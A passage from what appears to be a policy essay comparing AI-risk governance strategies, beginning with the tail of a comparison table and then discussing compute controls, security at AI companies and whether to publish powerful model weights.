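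| Bernardi and colleagues | More as costs fall | Controls become less feasible | Improves with preparation | Avoid, defend and remedy | Helps supply defensive AI |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Wide access makes some misuse likely | Capable models stay widely available | Can improve with investment | Resilience and institutional reform | Useful as one defence among many |

Many of these strategies are compatible. Better security at AI companies, for instance, protects Karnofsky's lead time, Toner's adaptation buffer and the limits in Scher and colleagues' treaty. A regulator could also use compute controls to delay a capability while software companies and hospitals prepare for it.

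Whether to publish model weights is harder to agree on. Publishing a powerful model's weights gives defenders everywhere a tool they can inspect and adapt, and makes them less dependent on a few companies. It also ends the lead over any holdout able to run the model. A government that is unsure could first let defenders use a new model under supervision, then decide whether to publish the weights after defenders have had time to fix the problems it finds.
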